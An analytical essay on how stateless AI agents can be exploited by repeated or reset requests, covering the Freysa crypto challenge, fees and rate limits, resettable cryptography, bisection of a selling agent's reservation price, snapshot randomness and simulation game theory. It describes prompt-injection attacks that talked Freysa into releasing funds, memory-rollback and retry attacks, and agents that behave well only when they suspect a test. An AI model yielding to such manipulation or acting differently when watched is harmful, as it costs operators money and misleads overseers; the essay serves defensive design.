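In November 2024 the developers of Freysa, an AI agent with control of a pot of cryptocurrency, invited the public to talk it into handing the pot over. Its instructions prohibited this. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost players $10, and each message after that cost 0.78 percent more than the last, up to a maximum of $4,500. The developers added 70 percent of the fees to the pot.

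When the 482nd message won, 195 people had played and the pot held $47,316. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the price of the last message as $449, while Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, puts it at $444 and the prize at around $45,000.

By The Block's figures, the last message was worth its $449 fee if it had at least about a 0.95 percent chance of winning the $47,316 prize. The true threshold was probably somewhat lower, since the rules also promised a share of the pot to whoever sent the last message before time ran out. One of the 482 messages succeeded, a rate of 0.2 percent, which would make a message worth only $98 on average. Paying $449 therefore made sense only for a player who thought his message was four or five times as likely to succeed as the average one. That belief may well have been reasonable. Willison notes that Freysa's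 instructions and code were public, so a careful player could have rehearsed on a copy and paid the fee only for a message that had worked there.

The players' fees also funded the prize, so the developers lost nothing when their agent gave in. An ordinary shop can't easily cover its mistakes this way, because few customers would pay 10 dollars to ask about a product.

Freysa's developers capped the price of a message at 20 dollars in a second game because, The Block reports, the cost of the first had scared people off. Somebody won the second game too and collected 12,920 dollars. With a pot that size, a 20-dollar message was worth sending if it had at least about a 0.15 percent chance of success.

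Newer models are harder to persuade. Willison (2026) discussed an open challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed, and credited developers for training models to resist injected instructions. He still would not trust such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed. As with the 30,000 bargaining tactics, a run of failures does not rule out rare successes. Even after 6,000 failures, similar attempts could still succeed about once in 2,000 tries. At 5 cents a try, a success would then cost 100 dollars on average, far less than a pot of 47,000 dollars.

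### Fees and deposits

A fee protects the agent if it raises the cost of each try above pv, the average gain per try. The traveller gains 10 cents per try on average and already spends 5, so a fee of 6 cents per request would make her lose money on average. An honest guest who asks five questions would pay 30 cents.

The fee has to grow with the amount the agent can lose. At the same success rate, an agent that could give away 47,000 dollars would need a fee of about 235 dollars per request. No ordinary customer would pay that, so when the possible loss is large, an operator does better to limit how much the agent can give away.

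A hotel could refund the fee for the request that leads to a booking. With a 10-cent fee, the traveller would lose 19.90 dollars on an average of 199 failed requests, on top of the 10 dollars her tries already cost. A guest who books on the third request would lose 20 cents. The fee would mainly burden people who compare several hotels and book elsewhere.

The fee for repeated requests also falls on customers who have to ask again because the agent mishandled their first request. In Li and colleagues' tests, even Claude Opus 5 failed on a third of single attempts. The hotel could waive the fee for these customers if it could tell which requests its agent had mishandled, but failures are hard to spot when the conversation ends with a normal goodbye.

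### Rate limits and waiting times

A limit of ten requests a day gives the traveller a 5 percent chance of success each day and about a 50 percent chance over two weeks. The limit protects the hotel if she needs a room tonight, but it does little to protect a shop that sells kettles all year, because a program can send ten requests a day indefinitely.

The limit also depends on how well the system checks whether different accounts belong to the same person. With 100 accounts, the traveller could make 1,000 requests in one day, enough for a 99 percent chance. If a new account costs *a* dollars and allows *k* requests in total, the limit adds *a/k* dollars to the cost of each request. A 1-dollar account with a lifetime limit of ten requests adds 10 cents, which is enough to stop her. If the allowance renews every day, the cost of the account is spread over more and more requests and soon becomes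 negligible.

Most honest guests would never notice a limit of ten requests, but a travel agent who books for 50 clients or a shopping agent that looks up prices for many users would reach it quickly. If the hotel counts requests by internet address, people in the same office or library use up each other's allowance. If it asks for a verified phone number or an identity document instead, it burdens people who have neither or would rather not hand them over.

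Waiting times restrict search in a similar way. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) studies a seller who has to sell by a deadline while offers arrive at random times. Suppose an exploiter gets one offer an hour on average, the offers are again worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and asking is free. With t hours left, the lowest offer worth taking is 100t/(t + 2) dollars, which is 75 dollars with six hours left and about 33 with one hour left. Without a deadline, the exploiter could wait for an offer close to 100 dollars.

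Forcing a wait between requests is a poor remedy when the exploiter has no deadline and the customers do. A program can wait an hour before asking again and deal with a thousand other agents in the meantime. The delay instead hurts customers such as a guest who has already arrived, mistyped the date and has to ask again.

### Offers that expire or bind

Offers that expire immediately, which shops often use to pressure customers, have little effect on a patient exploiter. *Applications. Markov Models* proves that the best rule is the same whether or not the searcher can return to earlier offers. The exploiter refuses an offer only if it is below a fixed threshold z. That offer will still be below z tomorrow, so the exploiter never wants to return to it.

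Expiry matters when the number of tries is limited. The tutorial *1B Optimal Stopping* compares a seller who can return to the best offer so far with one who loses every offer she refuses. With ten free tries at offers worth 0 to 100 dollars, the first seller gets 91 dollars on average and the second, choosing as well as possible, gets 86. Making offers expire is a weak defence if it lowers the exploiter's takings by only 5 dollars, and it is hard on honest customers who want to check another shop or ask their spouse before they decide.

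Bans on cancellation have much the same weakness. They stop an exploiter from booking every tolerable offer and later cancelling all but the best. But an exploiter who can easily repeat a request can wait for a good offer and book once. Meanwhile, guests whose plans change lose their money.

An operator gains much more by making the agent's first answer final. The same guest then gets the same price for the same room for the rest of the day, however often she asks, and if the agent has refused 160 dollars, it keeps refusing it. This reduces N to one, so the exploiter can no longer choose among the agent's answers. In the example with offers worth 0 to 100 dollars, its average falls from 98 after costs to 50. The operator should still be able to withdraw an obvious error, because otherwise a guest who was offered a room for 1 dollar could keep that price.

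Keeping to the first answer harms guests whose first request went wrong. Someone who forgot to mention a membership discount, or whom the assistant misunderstood, needs a different answer the second time. The hotel can allow a new answer when the facts of the request have changed, but an exploiter will then change the facts, for instance by asking for a late breakfast. The hotel also has to recognise returning guests, and a stateless assistant needs the hotel's records to do that. If the hotel treats each new e-mail address as a new guest, an exploiter can get another attempt by creating a free address.

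## What cryptography says about opponents who can reset you

Fees and request limits work only if the operator can recognise a returning customer. Cryptographers have studied opponents who prevent this by resetting a device to its starting state as often as they like, so that it keeps no record of earlier conversations. The original concern was smart cards, which carry a chip that proves the holder's identity. An ordinary smart card has no internal power supply, so a thief can reset it by disconnecting it from the reader.

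### Proving a secret without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A smart card can use one to prove to a card reader that it holds a secret number. The card must not reveal the number itself, because a dishonest reader could use it to impersonate the card.

The standard example uses arithmetic with remainders. Choose a number n, here 77, and keep only what is left after dividing by 77. The card's secret is x = 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves 23, and the card's owner publishes 23. The card then proves that it knows a square root of 23:

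1. The card picks a random number r, say 3, and sends its square, 9.
2. The reader picks a question at random, either 0 or 1.
3. If the question is 0, the card answers with r, which is 3. If it is 1, the card answers with x times r, which is 30.

The reader checks the answer by squaring it. The square of 3 is 9, as required. The square of 30 is 900, which leaves a remainder of 53 when divided by 77, and so does 23 × 9 = 207. An impostor who doesn't know x can prepare for only one of the two questions, so each round exposes the impostor half the time. The chance of an impostor passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

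A round gives the reader no useful information because the reader could have produced the same messages alone. It could start with the answer 30 and work backwards to the 9 that the card would have sent first. With n = 77, anybody can find the secret by trying every number. Real cards use values of n hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can then find the secret in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

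### Two answers from one random number

The proof is safe only if the card picks a new r for every round. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, asked what happens when an opponent can restart the prover with the same random choices. A dishonest reader runs the example twice:

| Run | Card sends | Reader asks | Card answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0 | 3 |
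| After a reset | 9 | 1 | 30 |

The first answer is r, which is 3, and the second is xr, which is 30. The card reader divides 30 by 3 to get the secret, x = 10. The card followed the rules both times, and neither run alone would have revealed anything.

If the card had picked a new number for the second run, say 5, it would have answered 50. Dividing 50 by 3 gives 68 in this arithmetic, because 3 × 68 = 204, which leaves 50. But 68 is not a square root of 23, so combining the two answers does not reveal one.

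Every proof of knowledge has this weakness, not just those based on square roots, as Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* (2001). Cryptographers define a prover as knowing a secret if an efficient program that is allowed to reset the prover could extract the secret from it. An attacker who can reset a real card can therefore extract its secret by running that program.

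Canetti and colleagues prove that, in this setting, an opponent who talks to several identical copies of the prover at once, all making the same random choices, gains nothing they couldn't get by resetting one copy. To continue an earlier conversation, the opponent resets the prover, repeats the old messages to bring it back to the same point, and then sends the new one. This takes more sessions, so ten parallel conversations of six exchanges each might need 60 sessions with a single copy.

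### Committing to the question first

Canetti and colleagues repair the proof with two standard tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. The recipient can't read the contents until the sender opens it, and the sender can't change them. A pseudorandom function turns any input into a number that looks random to outsiders but is always the same for the same input. The card receives a secret function of this kind once, and resets don't change it.

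Canetti and colleagues apply the method to a proof about colouring a network with three colours. Applied to the square-root example, the steps are:

1. The reader seals its question in an envelope and sends the envelope.
2. The card applies its secret function to the sealed envelope and uses the result as r.
3. The card sends the square of r.
4. The reader opens the envelope. If the opening is invalid, the card stops.
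5. The card answers the question.

Suppose the secret function gives 3 for envelope A and 5 for envelope B.

| Run | Envelope | Question inside | Card sends | Card answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| After a reset | A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| After another reset | B | 1 | 25 | 50 |

If the reader sends envelope A again, it gets the same conversation again. If it sends a new envelope, the random number is new too, so it can't combine the answers 3 and 50. Its only other choice is to refuse to open the envelope, and then it gets no answer.

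The order of the steps is essential. In the original proof, the card chooses r before it receives anything from the reader. A secret function would not help there, because its input, and therefore r, would be the same after every reset. The reader could then switch from question 0 to question 1 as before. The random number has to depend on whatever the opponent would want to change after a reset.

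The envelope must also hide the question from the card and prevent the reader from changing it. If a card could read the question in advance, an impostor could prepare for it. If the reader could open envelope A as either 0 or 1, it would get both answers for the same r, and the division would work again.

Canetti and colleagues proved that the short version of their repaired proof hides which of several possible secrets the prover is using, but they could not prove that it reveals nothing. To get full zero-knowledge, they applied the same method to a longer proof.

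Bellare and colleagues have a simpler solution for identity cards. The card signs a random document chosen by the card reader, using a signature method that needs no randomness or memory. After a reset, the card gives the same document the same signature, and it gives a new document a signature that the card reader could have requested anyway. The signing key stays secret no matter how many signatures the card reader collects.

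### What a reset still allows

*Resettably Secure Computation* (Goyal and Sahai, 2009) extends this work from proofs to any calculation on two parties' private inputs. It defines security by comparison with an imaginary trusted helper. The card and its user each privately give the helper an input, and the helper calculates an agreed function and returns only the result. The user may also reset the helper and start again with a different input.

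Goyal and Sahai prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a protocol as safe as this helper. Someone who resets the card mid-conversation, or a thousand times, learns no more than they could by repeatedly asking the helper for the function's value. The card doesn't need to keep any memory or generate fresh random numbers.

How much this guarantee protects depends on the function. One of Goyal and Sahai's examples is a card that signs messages hidden from it, provided they satisfy some condition. An attacker who resets the card a thousand times may get a thousand signatures, but won't learn the signing key or get a signature on a message that fails the condition.

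The guarantee gives almost no protection in the millionaires' problem, where two people want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. Suppose a card holds Anna's fortune, which is less than a million dollars, and Ben can reset the card. He claims to have 500,000 dollars and learns that Anna has more. He resets the card, claims to have 750,000 and learns that she has less. After 20 comparisons he knows her fortune to the dollar, even though the protocol worked correctly and each run revealed only who was richer. Goyal and Sahai therefore call the resettable setting unsuitable for this function.

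Better software can't remove the limit. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) explains that anyone who can run a program on one input of their choice can copy it and run it on as many as they like. Programs that work only once therefore need something that nobody can copy, such as a special memory chip or a quantum state. Goyal and Sahai offer a fallback for ordinary devices, in which a card can have the traditional guarantee of a single run if nobody resets it and the weaker guarantee if somebody does.

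### Finding a reservation price in ten questions

A reservation price is a secret threshold, like Anna's fortune. A copy of the agent doesn't contain it, but an exploiter who can reset the deployed agent can find it by bisection, halving the range of possible values with each question.

Suppose a selling agent's lowest acceptable price is 613 dollars, and the buyer knows only that it is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The buyer asks whether the agent would accept a particular price, and resets the agent before asking about another. The agent rejects 511 dollars, accepts 767 and 639, rejects 575 and 607, accepts 623 and 615, rejects 611, accepts 613 and rejects 612. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so ten questions reduce 1,024 to one. At an assumed 5 cents a question, the search costs 50 cents.

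Zhang and colleagues instructed the agents in their price negotiations never to reveal their reservation price in a message or accept a worse price. An agent could obey both instructions and still give away its reservation price to an opponent who can reset it, because its yes or no answers to repeated offers are enough to work it out.

To see what the secret is worth, suppose the buyer values the good at 800 dollars and the seller's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. If the buyer can make only one offer, p, the seller accepts with probability p/1,000. The expected profit is

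(800 − p) × p/1,000

which is highest at p = 400, where it equals 160 dollars. With free resets, the buyer learns the reservation price r and pays exactly that whenever it is below 800. The expected profit is then

∫₀⁸⁰⁰ (800 − r)/1,000 dr = 320

Resets double the buyer's profit. With a single offer of 400 dollars, the parties trade 40 percent of the time and the seller gains 80 dollars on average. With resets, they trade 80 percent of the time and the seller gains nothing. Half of the buyer's extra profit is the 80 dollars the seller no longer gains, and the other half comes from deals that the single offer would have missed.

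Most of the benefit comes from the first few questions. With one question, the buyer can ask whether the agent would accept $267, then offer $267 after a yes and $533 after a no. With k free questions, the buyer can choose among 2^k final offers, and the best expected profit is 320 × 2^k/(2^k + 1).

| Free questions before the offer | Buyer's expected profit, in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 1 | 213 |
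| 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 284 |
| 4 | 301 |
| 10 | 320 |

Even a fee of 10 dollars a question wouldn't protect the seller. The buyer could pay 40 dollars for four questions and still expect 261 dollars after fees, 101 dollars more than from a single offer. Cryptographic definitions don't include such fees, since they require a protocol to withstand as many questions as an efficient opponent could ask.

Bisection works only if the buyer can walk away from an accepted offer. If every yes is a binding sale, the search above ends at the second question, and the buyer pays $767. But the buyer can instead start at $0 and offer one dollar more in each new session. The first yes then comes at $613, on the 614th offer, and the queries cost $30.70 in total. Binding acceptances therefore make the search slower and more expensive but don't hide the price. To hide it, the operator also has to make refusals carry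 over from one session to the next.

A person in the same position could mislead the other side. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) studies a seller who repeatedly offers the same kind of good to the same buyer. The seller can use bisection to find how much a truthful buyer values the good, but a buyer who knows the method can get prices below half that value by lying once. Suppose she values the good at $800 and the seller starts at $500. If she accepts, she gains $300 and the next price is $750. If she refuses, the seller concludes that $500 was too high and asks for $250, at which she gains $550. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) likewise finds that a seller can't benefit from basing prices on past purchases if the buyer looks ahead.

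The lie is profitable because the same buyer gets the lower price later. A stateless agent that refuses a good offer has no later round in which to benefit from the refusal. Its operator can tell it to refuse offers below 700 dollars even though 613 would be acceptable, but the buyer can then find the 700-dollar threshold by bisection and pay exactly that. The operator gains 87 dollars on each such sale but loses every customer who would have paid between 613 and 700.

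### Snapshots that repeat random numbers

Repeated random choices turned out to be dangerous in practice. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its user can save a snapshot of its entire state and restore it later. Security experts recommended browsing the web in one, because restoring a clean snapshot removes anything harmful that a website has installed. But the snapshot also contains any random numbers that programs have generated and not yet used.

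Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, tested whether resetting a virtual machine compromises a browser's encryption. They opened a browser, took a snapshot of the machine, and reset to it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. In every trial where the user had barely moved the mouse, Firefox sent both sites the same secret, which browser and site use to derive their encryption keys. Chrome on Linux did the same if it had visited one secure site before the snapshot. Either site could therefore work out the keys that protected the user's connection to the other.

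Web servers could lose even more, because an attacker could learn their secret keys. A server running the widely used Apache software proved its identity with a type of signature that needs a new random number each time. Two signatures made with the same number give an attacker two equations with the same two unknowns, the random number and the secret key, so the attacker can solve for both. This is the same mistake as in the example of dividing 30 by 3, with more complicated arithmetic.

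Ristenpart and Yilek restarted such a server from one snapshot five times in each of six set-ups, and compared the runs in pairs. They could extract the key from all 20 pairs under one brand of virtual-machine software and from 10 of 40 under another. Apache mixed the current time into its random numbers, which should have prevented the repeats, but restarted servers often began answering visitors before correcting their clocks.

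Collecting new randomness after a restart is hard because restoring the snapshot also resets the operating system's supply. Ristenpart and Yilek therefore suggest feeding each random number into a function along with the message and keys, and using the output instead. Different messages then get different numbers even if the original number repeats, much as different envelopes did in the repaired proof. Encrypting the same message twice with a repeated number reveals only that the two messages are identical.

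Cloud services have since made snapshots more common. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes services such as Amazon's AWS Lambda, which can save time by starting many machines from copies of one snapshot. The Linux developer Donenfeld (2022) proposed making Linux restart its random-number generator when it detects that the machine has been copied or rolled back. Linux now does this, but other programs on the machine can still produce identical "random" numbers, according to the FOSDEM conference talk *#snapsafety*.

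AI agents often run programs in virtual machines of this kind. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one service, E2B, that can start several machines from a single snapshot that includes the contents of memory. A program that had stored random numbers before the snapshot could repeat them in every copy.

### How far the analogy with AI agents goes

The theorems are about smart cards and exactly defined functions, so applying them to a bargaining agent is an analogy. Goyal and Sahai's limit carries over best, because it depends only on the answers, not on what produces them. If an agent compares offers with a fixed threshold and can't tell how many it has already answered, training it to be discreet won't keep the threshold secret.

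Random mistakes only slow the search down. Suppose the agent gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The buyer can ask each of the ten questions nine times and go with the majority. If the mistakes are independent, this finds the right price about 99 percent of the time, and the 90 questions cost $4.50.

A limit on the number of questions works only if the opponent can't reset the record of them. A hotel guest can't reset the hotel's own log, but an attacker who controls the machine may be able to. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose stored memory nobody can alter undetected. An attacker can still replace that memory with an older, genuine version. In one example, the older file restores a reviewer's access to confidential data after the owner has withdrawn it.

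The square-root attack is less relevant because it works only if the target repeats its random choices, and an agent usually makes new ones in each session. Exploiters who host a copy can fix its random choices, but the copy doesn't hold the operator's secrets.

Fresh randomness protects a smart card because one value of r is as safe as another, but some of an agent's draws are less safe than others. The traveller who keeps asking for the 180-dollar room at 160 is waiting for the one draw in 200 that makes the assistant agree, and each new draw gives her another chance. Wu and colleagues describe the same danger when someone repeatedly restores an agent to the moment before a security decision, and call it "retry amplification".

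New draws can also cause losses when an agent repeats an action by mistake. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that made a payment, crashed and restarted from a point before the payment. The simulated bank would have rejected a second request with the same reference number, but the restarted agent made up a new number, and the bank paid twice in all ten trials. It never paid twice without a restart. Unlike the web servers, which failed because they repeated a random number, this agent failed because it generated a new one. A reference number calculated from the invoice would have stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues instead propose keeping a log outside the agent, so that a repeated payment request returns the first result and moves no money.

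A second difference is that people use agents to get information. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, but a hotel's assistant that revealed nothing about prices couldn't sell a room. A guest who hears that 150 dollars is too low has learned something useful, and so has an exploiter searching for the limit. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) adapt cryptographic definitions of security to AI systems. They observe that no algorithm can define what makes a general-purpose system's answer correct or useful, so their definitions assume a test that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Somebody still has to supply that test, whereas the designers of a smart card can say exactly what the card reader may learn.

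Conversation also lacks the fixed rules that the repair depends on. A card reader can seal its question in advance because it has only two to choose from. The traveller decides what to ask next after hearing the last answer, and she can word the same request in many ways. The hotel could derive its assistant's random draws from each message and a secret seed, so that an exact repeat always got the same reply. But "160 dollars, please" and "could you do 160?" are different messages, so the second would get a new draw. A card reader gains nothing by sending a new envelope, but the traveller gets another one-in-200 chance of a cheap room each time she rewords her request.

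## Fixed answers or deliberate randomness

A hotel could stop the traveller from repeating an offer until she gets a lucky answer by removing randomness from its assistant. Suppose the assistant always accepts 165 dollars or more for the 180-dollar room and always refuses less. If the traveller has a good copy of the assistant, including its instructions, she can still find the limit in private and offer exactly 165 dollars on her first visit.

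If the assistant instead draws a new limit between 160 and 180 dollars for every request, the traveller can learn only the odds of acceptance from a copy. But an offer of 161 dollars succeeds one time in 20, so if she keeps repeating it at 5 cents a try, she spends a dollar on average to get the room for 161. The hotel receives 4 dollars less than it would with the fixed limit, even though the random limit has a higher average, 170 dollars.

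Fixed answers protect an agent from people who repeat a request until they get the answer they want, but also make the agent easier to predict than random answers do. The better choice depends partly on whether an exploiter can more easily copy the agent or repeat requests to it. It also depends on who is predicting the agent, because some predictors would deal honestly with it if they could be sure how it would act.

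### Knowing the move or only the odds

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then choose the best reply. In the sequel, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the player can learn only the probabilities of the other's actions. In both papers, the simulated player knows that it may be simulated but can't tell when.

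Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and it uses a random-number generator to play each move a third of the time. Alice wins every game if she can predict the generator, but learning only that each move has a probability of one third gives her no advantage.

The robot has to do the randomising itself. If Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that always plays rock, either kind of simulation reveals the move. A hotel makes the same mistake if it draws a random minimum price each morning and writes it into the assistant's instructions, because anyone who obtains the instructions learns the price.

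Language models are also bad at making random choices. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, become worse at being random when they are trained further to be helpful assistants. An operator who wants unpredictable moves should have ordinary software generate the random numbers.

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. The 2023 paper proves that in every game of this kind, the option to simulate can help only the simulator. Haggling is similar when both sides would rather trade than walk away, since every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer.

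### When being predictable earns trust

Other games reward predictability. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it 100,000 dollars, which it can turn into a profit of 40,000. It can then split the profit with her or keep her money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

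If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more from betrayal. Alice knows this and walks out, so both get nothing instead of 20 each.

Suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn the robot's exact move. Always checking would waste her money, because Bob would then always cooperate, but if she never checked, he would always betray her. In a stable outcome between these extremes, Bob betrays her 2 percent of the time, and Alice checks 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts him. A check then saves her 100 in one case in 50, an average of 2, which is what it costs. Betrayal earns Bob 100 in the 20 percent of cases where she doesn't check, an average of 20, which is what he gets by cooperating. Alice makes 17.6 on average and Bob makes 20.

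If the price of a check fell to 1, Bob would betray Alice half as often, but she would still check 80 percent of the time because that share depends only on Bob's payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap, exact simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. Simulation doesn't guarantee that outcome, because Alice still walks out without checking if she is convinced that Bob will betray her.

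So a predictable agent is not always exploited. If customers can test a copy of a supplier's purchasing agent, the supplier may win business that nobody would give to a supplier with an unknown agent.

### Why the odds are not enough

Now let Alice's 2 buy only the robot's probabilities. Bob has a robot that always cooperates, and he considers replacing it with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Alice would see the 1 percent risk and lend anyway, since she still expects to make 18.8. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8. If the robot cooperates with probability q, Alice is willing to lend as long as

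20q − 100(1 − q) ≥ 0

which means that q must be at least 100/120, or about 83 percent. At that point Bob makes 33.3 on average and Alice makes nothing, or loses 2 once she counts the price of the check. She therefore has no reason to check. Without checks Bob is better off betraying her every time, so she walks out and the benefit of simulation is gone.

If Bob cooperated 85 percent of the time, the lender would have enough to cover the check. But she has already paid for the check when she decides whether to lend, and at that point she would accept 83 percent, so Bob has no reason to offer more.

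An agent can't profit from occasional random betrayal if the other player learns its exact move in advance. A robot that betrays one time in six, for example, is caught each time it does and gains nothing. But a copy of a language-model agent that makes its own random draws reveals only the odds of betrayal, so an agent that wants the trust that comes from having its exact move known has to give up its hidden randomness.

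A partial remedy is to let Alice also lend on safer terms, under which each side makes 10 if the robot cooperates, and a betrayal costs her 25 and earns Bob 25. The robot can't tell which terms she chose. If it cooperates less than 75/85 of the time, about 88 percent, Alice switches to the safer terms, and Bob loses more from the switch than he gains from the extra betrayals. He therefore keeps the robot's cooperation at that rate, but occasionally sends one that always betrays, which makes checking worthwhile. With a check that costs 2, Alice then makes about 3.4 on average and Bob about 17.2.

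Kovařík and colleagues also prove that the remedy fails if, before it acts, the robot sees how far Alice trusts it. A shop's AI assistant is usually in that position, because it reads the customer's offer before it replies.

Exact prediction can also prevent cooperation that would be possible if random choices stayed hidden. In an example from the 2023 paper, two partners start a business that earns each of them 100. One then locks her share behind a four-letter password. Her partner doesn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. If he could simulate her exactly, he would know the password, so she would refuse to join the business. But if he could learn only the probability of her choosing each password, a randomly generated one would still be safe.

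### Agents that don't know whether they are real

Simulation builds trust only if the simulated agent can't tell it is being simulated. A capable agent might cooperate when it notices signs of a test and betray otherwise. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other side could hand over fake code, or change the agent after sharing its code. An exploiter could therefore let its victims inspect an honest agent and then deploy a different one.

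If agents can't tell whether they are real or simulated, their uncertainty can support cooperation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Before acting, the agents watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation. One simulation doesn't produce cooperation, because agents who have watched it know they are real, and they betray each other.

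But if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1 percent chance at each level that the device refuses to start another, the game is played 100 times on average, and only once for real. An agent that betrays is probably inside a simulation, where betrayal only warns the agents watching. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to repeating the same game indefinitely, so threats to stop cooperating work even in a single real encounter.

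The same threats can enforce unfair terms. One agent could demand that the other accept a betrayal whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and refuse all cooperation if the other rejects those terms. Being simulated can therefore expose an agent to extortion as well as make it a trusted partner.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent may also have a reason to randomise when nobody is trying to predict it. The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), and *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) restates it. A driver leaving a bar has to take the second exit to get home. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

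| What happens | Worth to the driver |
|---|---|
| He takes the first exit | 0 |
| He takes the second exit, which leads home | 4 |
| He passes both | 1 |

He can't follow the obvious plan of passing the first exit and taking the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But suppose he continues with probability x at each exit. He then gets home with probability x(1 − x) and passes both exits with probability x², so his average payoff is

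4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a suitably weighted coin is better than either fixed plan.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) uses "absent-minded" only for an agent that can't remember whether it has already made a decision. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a single decision-maker who is not absent-minded always has a fixed plan at least as good as any random one, so ordinary forgetfulness isn't enough to make a random plan better than every fixed one.

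A stateless agent is absent-minded whenever two of its sessions start from the same text. Sometimes its operator cannot avoid this. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to store information about them.

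Suppose a company starts a stateless agent on Monday and again on Tuesday, with identical instructions to sell a block of concert tickets. The tickets bring in nothing extra if the agent sells on Monday, 4,000 dollars if it sells on Tuesday, and 1,000 if it never sells and the company returns them. The best random policy earns 1,333 dollars on average. If the instructions include the day of the week, the agent can earn 4,000, so telling it the day helps much more than letting it randomize.

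The agent also has to draw separately each day. If it made the same draw on both days, it would sell on Monday a third of the time and otherwise never sell, for an average of 667 dollars, which is less than it would get by always waiting.

Simulation can also put an agent in the driver's position. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave an open box containing 1,000 dollars. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that runs several simulations and follows the majority. With three simulations, a player who takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times makes eight cents more on average than one who never does. The player occasionally collects the extra 1,000 dollars, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes.

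None of this is a reason to randomise against someone who resamples. The driver meets at most two exits, but the traveller can ask the hotel's assistant as often as they like, so the assistant does best never to agree to a bad price.

### Using a secret seed

An operator can try to combine the advantages of fixed and random answers by calculating the agent's random choices from the request and a secret number (the seed), much as the repaired smart card does. The same request then always gets the same answer, but an attacker testing a copy without the seed can learn only how likely each answer is.

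AI companies already use something similar to mark text. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) explains that Anthropic's watermark for Claude uses a secret key and the preceding words to influence which likely word comes next, which leaves a pattern that Anthropic can detect. Anthropic extended the watermark to three older models in November (*Release notes*, 2026). The watermark shows that a provider can use a secret key in sampling on a large scale, although its purpose is detection rather than repeatable answers.

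A secret seed works best when the other side has to commit before it sees the agent's choice. Suppose a company's purchasing agent closely examines one invoice in ten. A supplier who pads an invoice gains 50 dollars if the agent doesn't examine it and loses 600 dollars' worth of business if the agent does, so padding loses 15 dollars on average. A supplier who could predict the choice from a copy of the agent would pad only the nine in every ten that the agent won't examine, and make 450 dollars. If the agent made a fresh draw for each submission, the supplier could withdraw any invoice chosen for examination and submit it again. Basing the draw on the seed and the company's own delivery number prevents both tactics.

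In a negotiation, the protection depends on what goes into the calculation with the seed:

| Combined with the seed | New wording | New account | Another night |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact message | New draw | Same draw | New draw |
| Account, room type and night | Same draw | New draw | New draw |
| Room type and night | Same draw | Same draw | New draw |

Fixing the answer to each exact message fails, because each rewording gives the traveller another chance. Turning off random sampling has the same weakness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with sampling turned off (temperature 0). The number of distinct answers averaged 24 percent of the number of runs when the input stayed the same, and 57 percent when it was altered slightly. Those figures count differences in wording, many of which wouldn't affect a price, but an exploiter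 needs only one answer that changes the price.

Leaving out the wording means software has to extract the facts from a conversation and decide which ones matter. Anything that takes no effort to change, such as a breakfast time or an e-mail address, is a bad input.

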